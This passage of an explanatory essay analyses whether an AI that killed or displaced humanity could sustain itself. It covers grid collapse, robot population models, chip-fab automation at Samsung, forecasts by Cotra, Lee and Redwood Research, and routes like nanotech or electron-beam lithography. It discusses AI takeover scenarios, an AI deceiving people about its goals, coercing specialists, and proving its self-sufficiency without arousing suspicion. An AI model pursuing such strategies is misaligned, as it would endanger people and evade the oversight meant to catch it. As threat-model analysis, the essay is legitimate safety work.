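| Days to weeks | Most regional grids | Nobody corrects the voltage, restarts plants or brings fuel |
| A few days after the grid | Data centers on backup generators | The diesel runs out |
| Months to a few years | Data centers with their own solar panels and batteries | Pumps, inverters and their spares fail |
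| Years to decades | Surviving chips and solar panels | They wear out |

The ranges are rough judgments, but they imply that nearly all of the world's AI computing would stop within weeks, even though most of the chips would still work. The AI's survival would depend on whether anything could keep running at the few sites that still had power, and then reach the idle hardware elsewhere.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

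Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. In an essay responding to him, AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power plants, make the spare parts and hold much of the knowledge behind advanced chips, so an AI that killed them would probably destroy what keeps it running.

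A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of that without testing its skills in the real world. Killing everyone first would mean risking its whole future on untested skills. People may find it hard to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, but they would much more easily notice it testing these skills beforehand by making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid.

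This last step is weaker than it looks, because companies may run the tests for the AI. If chipmakers and utilities hand jobs over to an AI one at a time to save money, it can openly prove its skills without arousing suspicion. Being able to see these tests protects people only if someone treats the end of AI's dependence on human labor as a danger rather than just good engineering.

The AI could also coerce or persuade the specialists until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts considers this harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the specialists work in many countries. The essay also limits its argument to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone, but it might still kill others and itself, as some humans do.

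One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways around some of them. The online forum discussion includes an attempt to do this.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

A participant in that discussion imagined that everyone had died and only an AI remained, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The AI can run another copy of itself on each chip and panel the robots salvage, and the robots can build more robots from scrap. Panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs perhaps for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Houses and data centers contain hundreds of millions more panels and chips. Restarting chipmaking would be slow, but this hardware would give the AI a long time to do it.

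The participant who expected the grid to fail within days replied that such robots and panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. After realizing that the imagined AI didn't need the grid, the participant conceded that it could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". The estimate of weeks or months is too pessimistic for the panels, which have no moving parts. The robots are the weaker part of the scenario, since today's models may need repairs after days or weeks.

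Whether the robots would die out can be put into a simple model. Suppose each robot builds b others a year on average, and d is the yearly rate at which robots fail beyond repair. If b is greater than d, the chance that a group of N robots eventually dies out is

(d/b)ᴺ

If each robot builds two others a year and lasts one year on average, a group of two robots has a 25% chance of dying out, while a group of 20 has less than a one-in-a-million chance. If robots fail faster than they build replacements, any group will eventually die out. Two robots would last barely a year, but a large group would last much longer. A group of a million that shrank by 10% a year would still number about 120,000 after two decades, which might give the AI time to improve the design.

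The amount of computing the AI needs at the start matters just as much. A 400-watt panel averages about 80 watts over day and night, assuming it delivers a fifth of its full output:

| What the AI runs on | Power | Panels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU with cooling | 1 kW | 13 |
| One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips | 132 kW | 1,650 |
| A large data center | 100 MW | 1.25 million |

At 20 panels a house, a rack would need the panels from about 80 houses, along with many batteries. Two robots couldn't collect and wire all that before they broke down, but a few hundred might. The data center would need the panels from more than 60,000 houses, so it could keep running only if its own power plant did.

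The two participants disagree mainly about these starting conditions. The optimist about rebuilding expects a future AI to need perhaps one chip to match one person. The skeptic expects the first AI capable of a takeover to need far more, and estimates that a recovery without modern industry would take 300 to 3,000 years, but doesn't explain that estimate. The skeptic's view of chip needs fits today's largest models better, since a single running copy usually needs several GPUs. But models of a given ability have been getting cheaper to run, so this evidence may not hold for long.

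Both could be right about different AIs. An AI that needs one chip and already controls thousands of sturdy robots has a decent chance of surviving without people, while one that needs a data center and has only two robots would almost certainly lose power before it could manage without them. AI Impacts' point about confidence applies to AIs between these two cases, which might survive but couldn't know it in advance.

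### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Salvage would only delay the hardware's failure, because machines would have to make new hardware to sustain themselves indefinitely. Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones toward that ability by comparing how much output a sector would lose without people with how much it would lose without AI.

After adequacy, when machines alone can first produce anything, comes parity, when removing the AI does more damage than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can now only hold a computer back. Invented figures for a chip industry that produces 100 units with everyone at work show the differences:

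| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI and its robots |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90 |
| Just past adequacy | 1 | 60 |
| Just past parity | 41 | 40 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 10 |

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. A farm would lose all its output without people and nearly all of it without tractors. For chipmaking, the comparison also needs a narrow definition of "machines", since nobody could make a modern chip without process tools.

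A small AI population may be able to survive if machines can do the necessary work just adequately. If 2% of chips fail each month and unaided machines can make 5,000 new ones a month, they can sustain 250,000 chips, however many there were originally. But the machines would have to be adequate in every essential sector at once, because a fab that could run itself would be useless if no machine could make photoresist.

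Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, tool makers, power plants and the rest of the chain. She thinks research may be near or past adequacy, though she expects today's agents would get stuck within weeks if they worked alone. She expects research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including those of miners, electricians and fab technicians, from far less data. Production would then depend mainly on putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

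The step from research to production is the least certain, because faster learning doesn't shorten the weeks a wafer spends in a fab.

### The forecasts

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median of mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in the AI supply chain and in war | Median of late 2034 |
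| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% within 20 years, median of 50 years, 10–20% never |
| dnhkng | End of dependence on people for chips | At least 10 to 20 years away |
| Yamakawa | Complete self-sufficiency | Possibly more than a century away |

The medians for parity come from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It uses a slightly different test of parity, which is whether a sector would do better to fire all its people than to go back to the AI of 2020. Its date is later partly because its target is harder and also includes everything needed to win wars.

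Redwood Research gives Cotra's median for parity in research as early 2030, and her median for parity in production is about two and a half years later. The gap she typically expects may be shorter, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these long delays push the later median out further. In Redwood Research's own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about 3.5 years apart. But if research parity comes before 2035, Redwood Research expects only about 1.75 years between the two milestones. Subtracting one median from another will therefore probably overestimate the warning time.

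Lee bases his forecast on how slowly physical technologies have spread, including delivery robots and self-driving taxis. He thinks that no robot prototype has a human's abilities and durability, and that once one exists, it would take 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. When Cotra asked whether steady annual doubling would justify extrapolating, he agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production has begun to grow, but said repairs were a separate problem.

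If about 50,000 humanoids ship in 2026 and the number doubles every year, annual shipments pass a million in 2031, 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2041. Even Lee's largest number would then be reached in 15 years, well before his median. So he and Cotra disagree more about whether today's robots count as the start of the doubling than about how fast factories can grow.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives two reasons to doubt the extrapolation. Doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from half a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage and manufacturers have barely begun to automate production.

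dnhkng gives a range of 10 to 20 years because an advanced fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build, and because ASML needed 17 years to develop EUV lithography. These delays don't add up to the essay's range. An AI that took over existing fabs wouldn't have to build new ones, and copying a working scanner should take less time than inventing it. The range depends mostly on the unwritten knowledge of fab staff, whose importance nobody has measured.

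The essay also describes how AI might damage its own supply chain. If software replaces office workers long before robots replace manual ones, mass unemployment could cut demand for phones, cars and other products that contain chips. According to dnhkng, a fab is unsustainable when running below 50 to 60% of capacity, and chemical suppliers may close a product line when too few customers remain. This would reduce the supply of chips without bringing robots any closer to replacing the workers who make them. So far, though, AI has raised demand for chips, and the essay's figures for the collapse are assumptions.

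The longest forecast, from Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), also has the weakest support. The paper lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, from self-repair to resource extraction. Yamakawa had language models rate the difficulty of each on a scale whose top level meant that a solution might take more than a century. The support is weak because these ratings are only estimates from language models of the time. The list is still useful, as is the finding that human help could greatly speed up the process, since people currently provide that help.

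### Does it pay to remove the last workers?

In setting her dates, Cotra assumes that AI systems would be deployed within a couple of years of becoming capable enough. In a footnote to her January post, she argues that the AI industry is less regulated than businesses that sell to consumers, that its culture favors new technology, and that AI companies could buy or build any part of the chain that automated too slowly. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the chain by then, so new ones would fit into existing routines.

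Her argument is stronger for chipmakers than for power companies, which must staff control rooms with certified people. Building a substitute for a slow supplier may also take longer than she allows for. dnhkng estimates seven to ten years for a rare-earth processing plant and two to three years for the approval of a new chemical supplier.

The Samsung dispute suggests that the largest saving from removing fab workers would come from avoiding strikes. Lee, who doubts that removing them would save much besides salaries, leaves this out. The union estimated that a full 18-day strike would cost 20 to 30 trillion won, or about $13.5 billion to $20 billion, according to All About Industries. That is $750 million to $1.1 billion a day. If the chip division's 78,000 Korean employees cost an assumed $100,000 a year each, their pay comes to about $21 million a day. By the union's estimate, each day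 of a strike would therefore cost the equivalent of 35 to 50 days of their pay.

The union had reason to exaggerate, but even a tenth of that loss would exceed the payroll. Chipmakers therefore have a strong incentive to prevent stoppages, whether from strikes or broken tools. They also have reason to be cautious about automation, because a new repair robot that caused one extra day of lost production a year could cancel a month's savings on the entire staff. They will probably automate quickly where a mistake would stop only one tool and slowly where it could stop the whole fab.

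Samsung's actions fit this pattern. Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* reports that the company wants fabs without staff by 2030 and has sped up the plan since the dispute. Samsung says that on the packaging lines it has already converted, production staff fell by about 85%, breakdowns fell by nearly 90%, and overall efficiency more than doubled. These are the company's own figures for a fraction of its lines, and packaging is a different job from making the wafers.

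In June 2026 Samsung also opened a data-sharing platform to more than 60 equipment suppliers. Error codes used to stay inside the fab for security reasons, so a supplier had to send someone to look at a broken machine. Now the supplier's specialists can diagnose the fault remotely, though a person or machine on site still has to repair it. Clubic reports that TSMC, SK hynix and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs around 2030.

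Samsung, SK hynix and the American memory maker Micron are working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*. Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, describes equipment that would work with any manufacturer's robots. Rivals would have little reason to do this unless they expected to use many robots from different makers. But a shared charger is little evidence that the robots can open an etch chamber, and setting a target for 2030 doesn't mean anyone will meet it.

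### Routes around today's factories

An AI might become self-sufficient without learning to run ASML's scanners. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

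The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why nanotech appears so often in extinction scenarios. An AI could build it quickly and in secret, and it would need neither workers nor a power grid. Ordinary robot factories would be visible, and people could attack them before they were finished. But many readers doubt that either superintelligence or nanotech is possible, so a scenario that requires both seems very unlikely to them. A superintelligence would be much more likely than people to make nanotech work, so if each had a 20% chance, the chance of both would be higher than the 4% expected if they were independent.

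Laboratory work also takes time. Until the first machines could copy themselves reliably, the AI would need people or capable robots to run experiments, and suppliers to provide the materials. If this route worked, it would shorten the time the AI depends on people but wouldn't eliminate it.

In the essay's alternative, an AI takes control of one country and has robots build more robots there. The essay names chip fabs as the main difficulty but allows only about a year for the whole project. That looks far too short, since even experienced builders with suppliers around the world take three to five years to complete a single fab.

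A less exotic route is to make chips by a slower method with simpler equipment. The forum participant who imagined the two robots points out that electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a beam of electrons, can print finer details than an EUV scanner, and that its machines are far easier to build. Industry doesn't use it for mass production because it is extremely slow. If one machine took 100 days to draw one layer on a wafer, matching a scanner that prints 220 wafers an hour would take more than 500,000 machines.

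An AI that only needed to replace failed chips could manage with far fewer new ones. If each wafer has 20 such layers, 1,000 machines could finish about 180 wafers a year. At 30 good chips per wafer, that is roughly 5,400 chips, enough to maintain a stock of 22,500 if 2% fail each month. This route avoids the need for Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's engineers, but most of the fab technician's work would remain. The AI would still need etching, deposition, pure chemicals and robots to maintain the 1,000 vacuum machines.

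### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on several things to watch. Cotra wants to know how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers make. If hands stay poor, she would want to know whether $100 million could buy a great one, since a lack of funding is a smaller obstacle than a lack of know-how. She expects general-purpose robot software, such as Google DeepMind's, to improve noticeably within a couple of years. If it stagnated completely, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

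Lee would move his forecast earlier if the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids improved faster than he expects.

Cotra and Lee interpret specialized automation differently. Cotra would count any machine that takes over work in the chain as progress, and would expect slower progress overall if machines didn't take over such work. Lee would take the success of specialized machines without many humanoids as a sign that people remain essential. Samsung's converted packaging lines support both views so far, because 85% of the production staff have gone and 15% remain. If later lines can run without those remaining workers, and without technicians brought in from elsewhere, Lee's view will be harder to defend.
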